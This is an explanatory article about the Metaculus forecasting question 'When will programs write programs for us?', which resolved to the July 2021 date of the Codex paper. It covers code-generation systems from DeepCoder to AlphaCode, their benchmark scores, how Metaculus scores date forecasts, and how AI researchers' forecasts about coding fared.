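# The Metaculus question "When will programs write programs for us?"

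## What did the question ask?

*When will programs write programs for us?* (2016) is a forecasting question on Metaculus, a public website where people predict future events and receive a score once the outcome is known. It asked when artificial intelligence would write working programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Metaculus recorded the answer as 7 July 2021, the date of a paper in which the AI company OpenAI described Codex, a language model for writing code. Forecasting had stopped eighteen months earlier, when the median prediction was November 2026.

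The question was number 405 on the site and opened on 31 December 2016. Two days later, Metaculus launched a series of sixteen questions called "AI Milestones". The launch post, Metaculus' *When will AI arrive?* (2017), pointed out that credible researchers' estimates for human-level AI ranged from ten years to "never", and argued that good decisions required some ability to predict how particular systems and capabilities would develop. Writing programs on request is one such capability. It is fairly modest compared with the subject of question 406, "When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?", because a system could satisfy question 405 by writing quite ordinary software.

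### How a date question works

Metaculus forecasters answer a "when" question by spreading probability over a range of dates, putting more of it where the event seems more likely. Adding up the probability up to any given date gives the chance that the event has happened by then. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) treats these date questions as a separate type from yes-or-no questions, which take a single probability, and questions about a number.

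Three dates, called quartiles, summarize the curve. A forecaster whose quartiles are 2020, 2025 and 2035 gives the event a 25% chance of happening by 2020, a 50% chance by 2025 and a 75% chance by 2035. The middle quartile is the median. A forecaster with a median of 2025 may still think the event is unlikely to happen in 2025 itself, because the median only marks the date with half the probability on each side.

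The site combines everyone's curves into a community prediction that gives recent forecasts more weight. By 2019, a forecast entered in early 2017 and never updated therefore counted for less than one that had just been updated. About 170 people took part in this question over its three years.

The forecasters' date axis had an uneven scale. Metaculus marked it at February 2017, March 2019, June 2023, February 2032 and January 2050. The first gap is about two years, and each later gap is roughly double the one before, as on a logarithmic scale. The first half of the axis covered about six years, and the second half covered more than twenty-six. This let forecasters be precise about the near future, but a curve that looked symmetrical on the screen had a long tail toward 2050 when measured in years.

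Forecasting ended on the close date, 1 January 2020. Metaculus resolved the question later, and the resolution date, 7 July 2021, is the date it assigned to the event. (The page also shows 31 December 2021 beside the word "Resolves", but that date concerns the settling of the question and is not its answer.) Since nobody could revise a forecast after the close, developments in 2020 and the first half of 2021 could not affect the community prediction.

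### From a description to a program

The challenge was for a computer to write a working program from a description in ordinary language. Compilers also fit the title's literal wording, since they had for decades taken a program in one language and written an equivalent program in another, but nobody in 2016 would have called that a milestone in AI. Archived copies of the question page omit the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide an answer, including any accuracy threshold, named test or rule about what evidence would count.

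The research field closest to the question is program synthesis, the automatic writing of a program from a specification of what it should do. The Stanford course lecture *Code Generation* (2023) lists four forms the specification can take: a logical formula, another program that does the same job (perhaps more slowly), a set of example inputs with their correct outputs, or a description in natural language.

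These forms require very different things of the user. Someone who can write the formula or the slower program has already done much of a programmer's work. Examples are easy to supply, but many different programs can fit the same few examples. A person who cannot program can give a description in English, but it tends to be vague in ways that only become clear when somebody tries to turn it into code. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* contrasts the use of short natural-language descriptions with classical work in the field, which relied on logical constraints or examples. Question 405 therefore required a kind of input that the established methods mostly did not use.

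Two systems from 2016 show roughly where the field stood at the start. One of them, *DeepCoder* (Balog et al., 2017), first circulated in November 2016 and worked only from examples of inputs and outputs. A user might supply the list 4, −3, 7 with the answer 11, and the list −1, 5 with the answer 5. One program that fits both is "keep the positive numbers and add them up". The system had to search for such a program, and a general-purpose language such as C++ has far too many possible programs to search. The researchers therefore built a small, special-purpose language of operations on whole numbers and lists, such as sorting, filtering and summing.

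A blind search is slow even in the small language. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate from the examples how likely each operation was to appear in the program. The network only supplied these estimates; a conventional search then built the program, trying the likely operations first. This made the search roughly ten times faster than it was without the network. The system could solve tasks like those among the most basic problems on programming competition websites, with programs at most five steps long.

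That was real progress on search, but it was far from what the question asked. *DeepCoder* could not read text. Competition problems are written in English, so a person had to turn each one into examples before the system could start. It also could not produce programs outside its small language, which ruled out nearly all the software people want written.

*Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation* (Ling et al., 2016) instead started from text, using cards from the trading-card games Magic: The Gathering and Hearthstone. Each card has a name, numbers such as its cost, and usually a line or two of English stating what it does in play. Open-source versions of the games already contained hand-written code for the cards, in Java for Magic and Python for Hearthstone, so the researchers had thousands of cards paired with the programs that implement them.

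Their network wrote the program for a card piece by piece. At each point it could generate the next character or copy a whole item from the card, such as the name or the cost. Copying helps because a card's name may be a word that wasn't in the training data, and spelling it out letter by letter makes mistakes more likely. The "latent" in the network's name refers to the choice between generating and copying, which the training data did not show. The training method therefore added up the probabilities of all the ways the network could have produced each stretch of code.

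For cards it had not seen in training, the network reproduced the hand-written code exactly in just under 5% of cases in both games. Two programs can differ in their wording and behave identically, so the share of usable programs may well have been higher. The researchers also tried a third collection, in which each English sentence paraphrased a single line of existing Python code, and there the figure for exact matches was about 62%. Much of the gap is probably due to how much the English leaves out. A paraphrase of one line of code already contains most of the design, whereas a card's text states an effect, and the programmer has to work out how the game should produce it.

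The card system was closer to the question than *DeepCoder* in that it took in English and wrote in languages that programmers use. But every program it wrote was a card for a game whose code already existed, and most of them had the same overall structure. The card network also produced its most probable text with no means of checking it, whereas *DeepCoder* could run a candidate program on the user's examples and discard it if the outputs were wrong. A system that met the description in number 405 would have to take instructions in English and deliver a program that ran correctly, for tasks well beyond lists of numbers or playing cards.

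## Why did it resolve to 7 July 2021?

The question very probably resolved to 7 July 2021 because OpenAI published its paper on Codex that day. The archived Metaculus question page has no administrator's note naming the event behind the answer, so the link is inferred from the date. *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) presented a model that wrote Python programs from English descriptions. This is so close to what the question asked that a coincidence is hard to believe.

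The closest alternative date is 29 June 2021, eight days earlier, when the code-hosting company GitHub announced Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types and that ran on a separate production version of Codex. An administrator looking for the first usable tool would have picked that date. But the paper reported measured success rates, which are much easier to compare with a written criterion than a product preview is. According to its guidance for question writers, Metaculus lets only its administrators resolve questions and rejects most questions that would take them more than about fifteen minutes to settle. That is too little time to run experiments on rival systems, so it is natural for them to rely on a published result.

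### How Codex wrote a program

Codex started as one of OpenAI's GPT language models. A GPT model learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and repeating. OpenAI took a GPT model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained it further on public Python code from GitHub. The code ran to hundreds of millions of lines, which Chen and colleagues note is far more than even experienced programmers see in a career.

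Much of that code follows a useful pattern. A Python function begins with a signature, which gives its name and inputs. Programmers often follow the signature with a docstring, which describes in English what the function does, and then write the working code. If a user types only the signature and docstring, a model that has learned this pattern will continue with code that fits the description. OpenAI therefore did not need a small special-purpose language or a separate search procedure, both of which *DeepCoder* had relied on.

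To find out whether the programs worked, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with about eight unit tests each. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. This is fairer than the exact matching researchers used for the trading-card programs in 2016, but it can be slightly too generous because a few tests won't catch every mistake. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub contained solutions to many existing ones, and Codex might have seen those solutions in training.

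(OpenAI reused the name in May 2025 for a cloud-based coding agent, which is a different product.)

### One attempt or a hundred

Codex can write a different program each time it receives the same description, because it picks each token partly at random, based on the probabilities it predicts. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. Chen and colleagues found that low temperatures worked best when Codex had a single attempt, and higher temperatures worked best when it had many. Variety helps when there are many attempts because only one has to be right.

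They therefore reported results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests for a problem. The obvious way to measure this is to generate k programs and see whether any of them works, but the result then depends heavily on luck. The researchers instead generated a larger number of programs, n, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

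C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k programs in which every program is wrong, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share in which at least one works.

Suppose Codex writes five programs for a problem and two are correct. For one attempt, three of the five possible choices are wrong, so pass@1 is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. For two attempts, three of the ten possible pairs contain only wrong programs, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Squaring the 60% failure rate would give 1 − 0.36, or 0.64, which is too low because it allows for drawing the same wrong program twice. For HumanEval, Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and averaged the scores over all 164 problems.

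With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems. GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model from 2020, solved none. GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI whose training text included some code, solved 11.6%. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 72.3% (70.2% in the paper's abstract).

The rise is large, but smaller than it would have been if all the problems had been equally hard for Codex. A 28.8% chance on each attempt would then have given it a 97% chance of at least one success in ten, but its actual score with ten attempts was 46.8%. So Codex solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Even with 100 attempts, it failed to solve more than a quarter of the set.

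The researchers also trained a second version, Codex-S, on problems more like those in the test. They suspected that Codex was held back by the configuration files, scripts and other code on GitHub that weren't self-contained functions. They collected about 10,000 problems from programming-contest and interview-practice websites, and about 40,000 more by running the automated tests of open-source projects and recording each function's inputs and outputs. To remove vague or impossible problems, they had Codex try each one 100 times and discarded those it never solved. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the test problems with one attempt at each and 77.5% with 100.

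A score for 100 attempts counts a problem as solved if any of the hundred programs works, but the hidden tests are needed to tell which one. A user without tests would be left with a hundred programs to read through. Chen and colleagues tried to get around this by having Codex-S write 100 programs for each problem and keeping the one whose tokens were most probable on average according to the model. The chosen program was correct for 44.5% of the problems. This is probably the best measure of what someone without tests could have got from the system, and it is much closer to the one-attempt score than to the score for 100.

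### Harder problems

HumanEval problems are short, and Chen and colleagues compared their difficulty to that of easy job-interview questions. Codex scored far lower when they tested it on APPS, a benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues had released earlier in 2021, with coding problems at introductory, interview and competition level. Codex had no special training on APPS, so each prompt included one example input and output to show the expected format.

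| Test | Model | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-J | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| HumanEval | Codex | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| HumanEval | Codex-S | 37.7% | 77.5% |
| APPS, introductory | Codex | 4.1% | 20.2% |
| APPS, interview | Codex | 0.14% | 2.0% |
| APPS, competition | Codex | 0.02% | 1.1% |

Codex's one-attempt scores on APPS slightly understate its ability, because Chen and colleagues used the same temperature for every number of attempts, and a lower one would have suited a single attempt better. The gap between the two benchmarks is still very large. GPT-Neo, which is less than a quarter of the size of Codex but had trained on APPS problems, solved 0.57% of the interview problems at the first attempt, about four times as many as Codex.

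Some programs failed because they were too slow. With 1,000 attempts, Codex solved 3.7% of the interview problems, or 7.9% if one also counts programs that gave no wrong answers but exceeded the three-second limit on some test. Such programs lose points in a programming contest but might be fast enough for somebody who only needs to run them once.

APPS problems also come with three sample inputs and outputs. Chen and colleagues had Codex write 1,000 programs for each problem and kept only those that got all three samples right. *DeepCoder* had checked its candidates against the user's examples in much the same way. A single program picked from those that remained passed the full tests on 22.8% of introductory problems, compared with 4.1% for one picked without the filter. At interview and competition level, Codex's pass rate was still around 3% with the filter.

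### Where Codex broke down

To study how Codex handled longer instructions, Chen and colleagues wrote descriptions that chained together simple operations on a piece of text, such as converting it to lowercase or removing every third character. They drew these from a set of thirteen. Each additional operation cut the share of correct programs by a factor of two to three, so four more would leave roughly a sixteenth to an eightieth of the original success rate. A human programmer who can carry out two such steps in a row can generally carry out six, so Codex seems to have handled instructions differently from people.

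Codex also made mistakes about which operation went with which variable. One example asks for a function that takes four numbers, x, y, z and w, adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four. Codex wrote code that changed x and y correctly but left w unchanged, and then returned only z times w. If x is 5, y is 1, z is 2 and w is 6, the right answer is 16 and the program returns 12. The code would run without an error, so a user who didn't check the result might not notice the mistake.

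Codex also sometimes made mistakes that were easier to spot, such as calling functions that did not exist or writing code that broke the rules of Python. It had more trouble with descriptions of whole systems than with descriptions of single functions. Chen and colleagues also found that when the user's existing code contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of, even if the instructions asked for correct code. They expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory computer science course to solve a larger share of problems than Codex could.

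### Was this the right date?

Without the written criteria, we can't check whether Codex met each one, but we can work out which criteria would make 7 July 2021 the right answer.

If the criteria allowed only one attempt at problems like those in HumanEval, both Codex and Codex-S would score above 25% but below 50%. Codex-S would still be below 50% if it submitted the most probable of 100 programs it had generated. With 100 attempts, both would score above 50%, and Codex-S would also pass 75%. Neither reaches 90% in any of these cases. If the criteria required problems like those in APPS, the only score to reach 25% would be the 25.02% on introductory problems with 1,000 attempts.

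A bar could also be too low to fit this date. EleutherAI released GPT-J in June 2021, so a requirement of 10% at the first attempt would give a date about a month earlier. However, GPT-J's HumanEval score first appeared in the Codex paper, so a rule that counted published evidence might still lead to 7 July. The date therefore fits best if the bar on HumanEval was between about 12% and 38% for a rule that allowed one attempt, or between about 28% and 77% for a rule that allowed 100.

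A rule that a system must solve half the problems is ambiguous unless it states the number of attempts, because Codex passes with 100 attempts and fails with one. Less than three weeks before the paper came out, someone opened a question that avoids this ambiguity. The title of Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level …* (2021) specifies that the AI must succeed on its first try.

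The argument for a later date is that people who ask for a program usually want one program that works, and Codex failed to deliver that for 71% of short, fairly easy functions. A function is also a small part of most software, and Codex got rapidly worse as descriptions grew longer. Somebody who took "write programs for us" to mean doing a substantial part of a programmer's job could reasonably have waited for AlphaCode, the programming-contest system DeepMind announced in February 2022, or for something later.

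Human programmers seldom get their code right the first time either, so defenders of the July date can argue that it seems unfair to hold a machine to one attempt. The argument has some merit, but it overstates how much Codex worked like a programmer. A programmer uses an error message to work out what to change, while Codex in these experiments started afresh each time and depended on tests that somebody else had written. The APPS filter is a better parallel, because the samples came with the task and the selection was automatic. Even with that filter, Codex solved fewer than a quarter of the introductory problems.

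The stronger reply is that Codex, unlike either of the 2016 systems, took ordinary English descriptions of many different tasks and wrote working code for them in one of the most widely used programming languages. It succeeded too often for luck to explain it. The question's title doesn't specify how reliably programs must write programs for us, so July 2021 is a defensible answer on a plain reading. It would be premature if the criteria required the generated programs to work more often than not on the first attempt.

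If Metaculus had waited for AlphaCode, the question would have resolved only about seven months later, still more than four years before the community's median forecast.

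## What did forecasters expect, and how did they score?

When forecasting ended on 1 January 2020, the community prediction had a median of 16 November 2026. The lower quartile was 27 March 2023 and the upper quartile was July 2032, so forecasters collectively gave the event a 50% chance of happening between those dates.

The resolution date was about five years and four months before the median forecast and more than twenty months before the lower quartile, so forecasters as a group had put the chance of such an early date below 25%. The miss looks worse counted from the day forecasting ended, because the median implied a wait of almost seven years and the actual wait was eighteen months.

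### A forecast frozen at the end of 2019

The question page still shows a median of November 2026, but that forecast dates from the end of 2019, so it doesn't show what people expected after Codex came out. It also predates GPT-3, released in 2020, and AlphaCode, released twenty-five months after the question closed.

The question probably closed early because of the site's rules. According to its *FAQ*, Metaculus used to advise question writers to end forecasting between half and two-thirds of the way from the opening date to the expected resolution, because its scoring system required it. This question opened on the last day of 2016, was scheduled to resolve on the last day of 2021, and closed after three years, 60% of the way through. For questions about an event that may or may not happen, Metaculus now advises closing shortly before the scheduled resolution. Under that rule, forecasters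 could have kept revising their dates until the event itself, and would have had about a year to take GPT-3 into account.

How the forecast moved between 2017 and 2019 is unknown, because the archived copies of this question's page preserve only the final figures. According to the Metaculus launch post, one aim of the AI Milestones series was to track how predictions changed over time.

### Height, not distance

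Metaculus gives the community prediction a baseline score of 9.3 and a peer score of 31.4 on this question. Both are positive, which means the prediction did better than each score's standard of comparison. That seems odd for a forecast that was wrong by more than five years.

Neither score existed while the question was open. Metaculus introduced them in November 2023 to replace an older points system, according to a note on its *Scoring System* page. Both are based on the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. With the log score, a forecaster's best strategy is to state what they believe. If the score were simply the probability given to the right answer, forecasters could do better by exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of predicting whether a fair die will land on six. Under that simpler rule, the true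 answer of one in six would score 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% would score 0.80.

For a date question, Metaculus uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the outcome rather than a probability, because the chance of the event happening at any exact instant is zero. The area under the curve is 1, so if the date axis is scaled to length 1, a forecaster who considers every part of it equally likely draws a flat line at height 1. A forecaster who is confident about a short stretch has a tall curve there and a very low one elsewhere.

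The score depends only on how high a forecaster's curve is at the right date. A forecaster whose median is one year off scores no better than one whose median is ten years off, unless their curve is also higher at that date. When Metaculus designed the new system, it considered switching to a score that rewards closeness. Many of the users it surveyed found the existing approach counterintuitive, but the survey showed no strong preference overall, and the site kept its method, which is slightly simpler.

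### What 9.3 means

The baseline score compares the forecast with a flat line:

Baseline score = 100 × [ln(p) − ln(b)] / 2

Here p is the height of the forecast at the outcome and b is the height of the flat line. The value of b is 1 if the answer must fall within the axis, 0.95 if Metaculus allows for answers beyond one end, and 0.9 if it allows for answers beyond both. A score of zero means that the forecast did as well as the flat line. Metaculus divides by two so that scores on questions like this one will have roughly the same average as scores on yes-or-no questions.

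The community's score of 9.3 implies that its curve was about 1.2 times as high as the flat line at July 2021. That is a small advantage over the flat line, which Metaculus describes as "pretty easy to beat". The average baseline score was 13 across all questions of this kind that the site had resolved by November 2023, and the lowest possible score is −230.

### Where the dates fall on the axis

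The flat line is flat on the question's own axis, which gives more room to near dates than to distant ones. Metaculus converts every range to a scale from 0 to 1, according to *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, and allows both linear and logarithmic scales. If the five marks on this axis are evenly spaced and run from one end to the other, a simple formula fits them closely:

position = ln(1 + t/24) / ln(1 + 395/24)

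Here t is the number of months since February 2017, and 395 is the number of months from then to January 2050. The formula gives the following positions.

| Date | Event or mark | Position on the axis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | First mark | 0% |
| March 2019 | Second mark | 25% |
| 1 January 2020 | Forecasting closes | 31% |
| 7 July 2021 | Answer | 41% |
| 27 March 2023 | Lower quartile | 49% |
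| June 2023 | Third mark | 50% |
| 16 November 2026 | Median | 62% |
| July 2032 | Upper quartile | 76% |
| January 2050 | Last mark | 100% |

The answer is eight points to the left of the lower quartile, on the slope of the curve rather than far out in its tail. Metaculus forecasters build their curves from bell-shaped pieces called logistic distributions. A single logistic curve with quartiles close to the community's would have a height of about 1.04 at July 2021 and would give the event about a 15% chance by then. These are rough estimates, because the real curve combined many people's forecasts and could have had a different shape. The forecast missed badly but not absurdly, since an outcome with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven.

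The stretched axis made the baseline harder to beat. The baseline, a flat line on this axis, has its median at June 2023, less than two years after the true date and more than three years closer to it than the community's median. On a linear axis, the flat line's median would have been in the middle of 2033, and the line would have been much lower at July 2021. The same community forecasts would then have scored about 38.

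The flat line also scores lower than the community because it never changes. On the last day of 2019, it still had 31% of its probability on dates that had passed. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI could have spread their probability evenly over the remaining dates each day. The height of their forecast would have risen from 1 to about 1.46 by the close date, and they would have scored about 10 over the life of the question, marginally more than the community's baseline score of 9.3. The community's score is therefore very weak evidence that forecasters knew anything about when programs would start to write programs.

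### Three years of forecasts, not one

That comparison has to cover the whole period the question was open, because Metaculus scores the forecast standing at every moment from the opening to the scheduled close and takes the average. This question was open for 1,096 days, so the community's forecasts in December 2019 account for less than 3% of its score. A forecast made in early 2017 that stood for a year accounts for about a third.

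The final median and quartiles therefore do not determine the score. The logistic curve described above would by itself earn between 2 and 7 points, depending on b. The actual average was slightly higher, which could mean that the community's earlier forecasts were somewhat better than its last one. But the difference is too small to support that conclusion, because the shape of the final curve is a guess.

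If an event happens while a question is still open, Metaculus fills the remaining time with zeros, which pulls the average toward zero. This event came after the close, so that did not apply. The question page also lists a "spot scoring time" of 2 January 2017, two days after the opening. A later edition of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that a spot score uses only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. The 9.3 and 31.4 are separate scores, averaged over time.

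### Why the peer score is higher

The peer score compares a forecast with the other forecasts on the same question. For a date question, it works out as:

Peer score = 100 × [ln(p) − average of ln(pᵢ)] / 2

Here the pᵢ are the heights of the other people's curves at the outcome. Zero means that the forecast did as well as the others did on average. (The general formula that Metaculus publishes has no division by two, but the maximum it lists for questions of this type, 408, only makes sense with one. The site keeps heights between 0.01 and about 35, and 100 times the logarithm of 35/0.01 is 816.)

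A peer score of 31.4 means the community's curve was almost 1.9 times as high at July 2021 as the geometric mean of the individual curves. Both scores use the same scale, so subtracting 31.4 from the community's score of 9.3 against the flat line gives the individuals' average score against that line, about −22. On average, the individual forecasters did clearly worse than the flat line, although the community did slightly better than it.

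This can happen because, with a logarithm, a very low curve lowers the score much more than a high one raises it. Suppose three forecasters' curves have heights of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.12 at the outcome, and b is 1. Their baseline scores are about 29, 9 and −106, which average about −22. If the combined forecast takes the middle height, 1.2, its baseline score is about 9 and its peer score is about 32. Those are nearly the figures for the real question, and two of the three forecasters beat the flat line. The third was almost sure that the event would not happen around that date, and that forecaster's score lowers the average without affecting the median.

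The real heights are unknown, and other combinations would give the same totals. But the example shows why Metaculus expects the community prediction to have a positive peer score on most questions, including ones where the crowd is badly wrong. How extreme the outliers are affects the average log score but not the median. So the 31.4 is a fair sign that somebody in 2019 would have done better to copy the community's curve than a randomly chosen forecaster's, but it doesn't show whether November 2026 was a good guess.

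## Was the miss typical of forecasts about AI and coding?

The miss was typical of forecasts about coding. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a similar milestone in 2026, which was also about five years too late. Forecasts about AI in general have a more mixed record, with some milestones arriving earlier than expected and others later.

### What AI researchers expected

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), machine learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. One task was to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort". Quicksort is a standard way to sort a list. It picks one item, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then does the same with each part. The AI would have to write the sorting program given only a specification of what counts as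 sorted and several examples of quicksort sorting lists.

The task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The median answers were a 10% chance within three years, a 50% chance within ten and a 90% chance within twenty, or roughly 2019, 2026 and 2036. AI Impacts gave other respondents a number of years and asked for a probability instead. That version usually produces later forecasts, but for this task the median chance at ten years was again 50%.

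In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander dates the achievement to 2021, so the researchers' median forecast was five years too late. Metaculus forecasters missed by about the same amount on question 405. In both cases the true date fell within the early part of the forecast range.

The match is a little less impressive than it looks, because ten years was a popular answer. It was the median answer for 15 of the 32 tasks, including assembling any Lego set and writing a Top 40 song. Many respondents may have used it to mean just "not soon, but not very far off".

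The 2021 date is also open to dispute. Codex was trained on public code, which includes many copies of quicksort, so its training data contained much more than a specification and some examples. When Rethink Priorities, a research organization, scored the survey in February 2023, its analyst counted the task as done, arguing that "given only" describes what the system receives when someone asks for the program. Another researcher, who had looked at the same milestones, strongly disagreed that language models should count. If they don't, Codex doesn't show that the task was done in 2021, and the size of the researchers' miss is unknown.

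### Good forecasts, then bad ones

Alexander graded the whole 2016 survey and found it hard to call it anything but "just right". Of the milestones he could judge, six had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been almost sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

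Rethink Priorities reached a similar conclusion using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything to come 1.5 times sooner, so neither general optimism nor pessimism would have helped.

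A score of 0.21 is only slightly better than answering 50% every time, but the scoring method was harsh. It rounded each forecast down to the last probability the researchers had stated. For the Python task they had given 10% at three years and 50% at ten, so after five and a half years their forecast counted as 10%. Their penalty on this task was 0.81, more than three times the penalty for a 50% answer.

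The analyst also noted that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in coding and text generation, and slower in games and robotics. These errors partly cancel out, so the average doesn't show the difference between fields. That difference is the best evidence that the miss on question 405 had something to do with coding in particular.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording, and the median forecast for the Python task was 2025. By Alexander's dating, AI had already been able to do it for about a year. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened, but that can't explain their other answers. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey ended, and Alexander's judges ruled that it achieved five new milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

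Nine milestones came earlier than the median dates respondents gave in 2022, and eight of those came before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance of happening. Well-calibrated forecasters would expect about three of the 32 tasks to come that early.

Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of a date. Someone who thinks of a problem as "about six years away" will say 2022 if asked in 2016 and 2028 if asked in 2022. If the problem is solved in 2023, the first answer will be off by one year and the second by five, though both came from the same guess. The typical forecast did move later by three years in the six years between the two surveys. The Python forecast moved earlier by one year, so respondents had noticed some progress in coding, though not nearly enough.

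In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that the medians for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average; 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. The Python task was not among the six that respondents expected to take more than ten years. Respondents also gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment processing website from scratch by 2028, a task much closer to a programmer's ordinary work than quicksort.

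### How AlphaCode worked

Other Metaculus questions about coding were still open when AlphaCode came out. It wrote programs for contest problems, which typically spend several paragraphs describing what the program must do without explaining how, so the programmer has to think of a method before writing any code. One example in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives two strings of letters and asks whether a person typing the first could end up with the second by sometimes pressing backspace instead of a letter.

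Li and colleagues first trained a language model on 715 gigabytes of public code in twelve programming languages. They then trained it on contest problems and people's solutions, each labelled correct or incorrect. When they gave AlphaCode a new problem, they always attached the "correct" label so that the model would imitate the correct solutions.

AlphaCode then wrote up to a million programs for each problem. Half were in Python and half in C++, and the researchers varied the topic and difficulty labels at random to get a wider range of approaches. They ran every program on the examples in the problem description and discarded the programs that gave wrong answers. This was the same idea as the APPS filter in the Codex paper, on a much larger scale. The filter removed about 99% of the programs, but that could still leave thousands, which is too many to sensibly submit in a contest.

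To choose among them, Li and colleagues trained a second model to generate new test inputs. They did not have the correct outputs for these inputs, but they could group programs that produced the same outputs. They then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. The largest groups were the most promising because correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones can be wrong in many ways.

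Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on ten contests held in December 2021 on Codeforces, a programming competition site. Each contest had more than 5,000 participants. On average, AlphaCode ranked within the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle, and needed 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Its estimated rating put it in the top 28% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. Without the ten-submission limit, its average rank rose to the top 48.8%, but it needed almost 29 submissions per solved problem.

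AlphaCode solved more problems when it wrote more programs for each, with diminishing returns. On a separate set of test problems, the best version solved 16.4% with a thousand programs per problem, 25.4% with ten thousand and 29.6% with a hundred thousand. A stripped-down version of the model did about as well as Codex, so most of AlphaCode's advantage came from its training on contest problems and from how it generated and chose programs.

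### The questions that were still open

Metaculus question 7398 asks when an AI will solve more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS on its first try, passing every test. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022), AlphaCode solved only 7.75% of competition tasks, even though it could generate many programs per problem. Codex had solved about 3% when it could filter its programs using the sample tests.

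It is unknown whether Codex or AlphaCode moved the forecast, because no surviving copy of it can be dated to before 2024. The median is nearly the same in each copy. It was 27 April 2027 in a listing from around October 2024 and 5 April 2027 in an undated copy of the question's Metaculus page. In October 2025 it was 26 May 2027, with a lower quartile of 27 September 2025 and an upper quartile of February 2030.

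The lower quartile had already passed when the October copy was made, so at least a quarter of the probability was on past dates. Either many of the 141 forecasters had not updated their predictions, or some thought an AI had already reached 80% but nobody had shown it.

Both are plausible given how strong AI had become at programming contests. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's report that its models solved all 12 problems at that year's International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved 11. The models solved the hardest problem on their ninth submission, so it would not count under a first-try rule. But they had solved nearly everything in a contest for the world's best student programmers, while the forecast date for solving a set of problems from 2021 was still more than a year and a half away.

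An AI could also reach 80% on APPS without solving 80% of the problems correctly. Li and colleagues found that existing collections of contest problems had too few test cases, and that 30% or more of the programs that passed them were wrong.

Forecasters did better with a narrower question. *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024) was limited to a single year and a public competition. The final forecast was about 1%, and the answer was no.

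In November 2025, Question 406, "When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?", had a median of 4 April 2028 from 626 forecasters, with quartiles of March 2026 and February 2033. It requires an AI that could build a general programming system, which could in turn write a speech-recognition system from scratch. Some commenters argue that AI can already do this, since a coding model can write a short script that trains a standard speech-recognition model on public recordings. Others take "from scratch" to mean that the AI must invent a new design, so the two groups may give dates years apart even if they agree about what AI can do.

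### When nobody runs the test

Some coding questions have remained unresolved long after forecasting closed. *Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?*, which Anthony posed as question 495, closed with a forecast of 63% from 108 people. Metaculus had still not resolved it in a copy of the page from around October 2024. The page's tags include Magic: The Gathering, Hearthstone, Java and Python, so the question almost certainly concerns the card-game programs that researchers tried to generate in 2016.

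If the criteria name that collection of cards, a "yes" requires someone to test a modern system on it and publish the result. Few researchers have much reason to go back to a test from 2016 when newer ones are harder and more useful. Metaculus also can't record a "no" before the deadline. While the question is open, readers can't tell from its status whether AI has failed the test or nobody has run it.

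Two other questions have no result to compare with their forecasts. LordNPython (2023), in *When will a free and public AI be able to write working …*, asked about programs of at least 50,000 lines. The forecast was July 2026, but Metaculus annulled the question in June 2024, so the forecast will never be scored. A yes-or-no question about bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines is still open. Its forecast probability of success before 2030 rose from 90% to 95% between the copies from around October 2024 and November 2025.

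Question 405 was lucky in this respect. A laboratory published a suitable test result for its own reasons, and Metaculus could use it.

### Why early answers come first

Charles Dillon's July 2021 study of Metaculus found that six of the seven AI date questions that had resolved did so earlier than forecasters expected. If early and late resolutions were equally likely, at least six of seven would be early only about 6% of the time. This suggests that forecasters were too cautious, though Dillon warned that the seven questions were not a fair sample.

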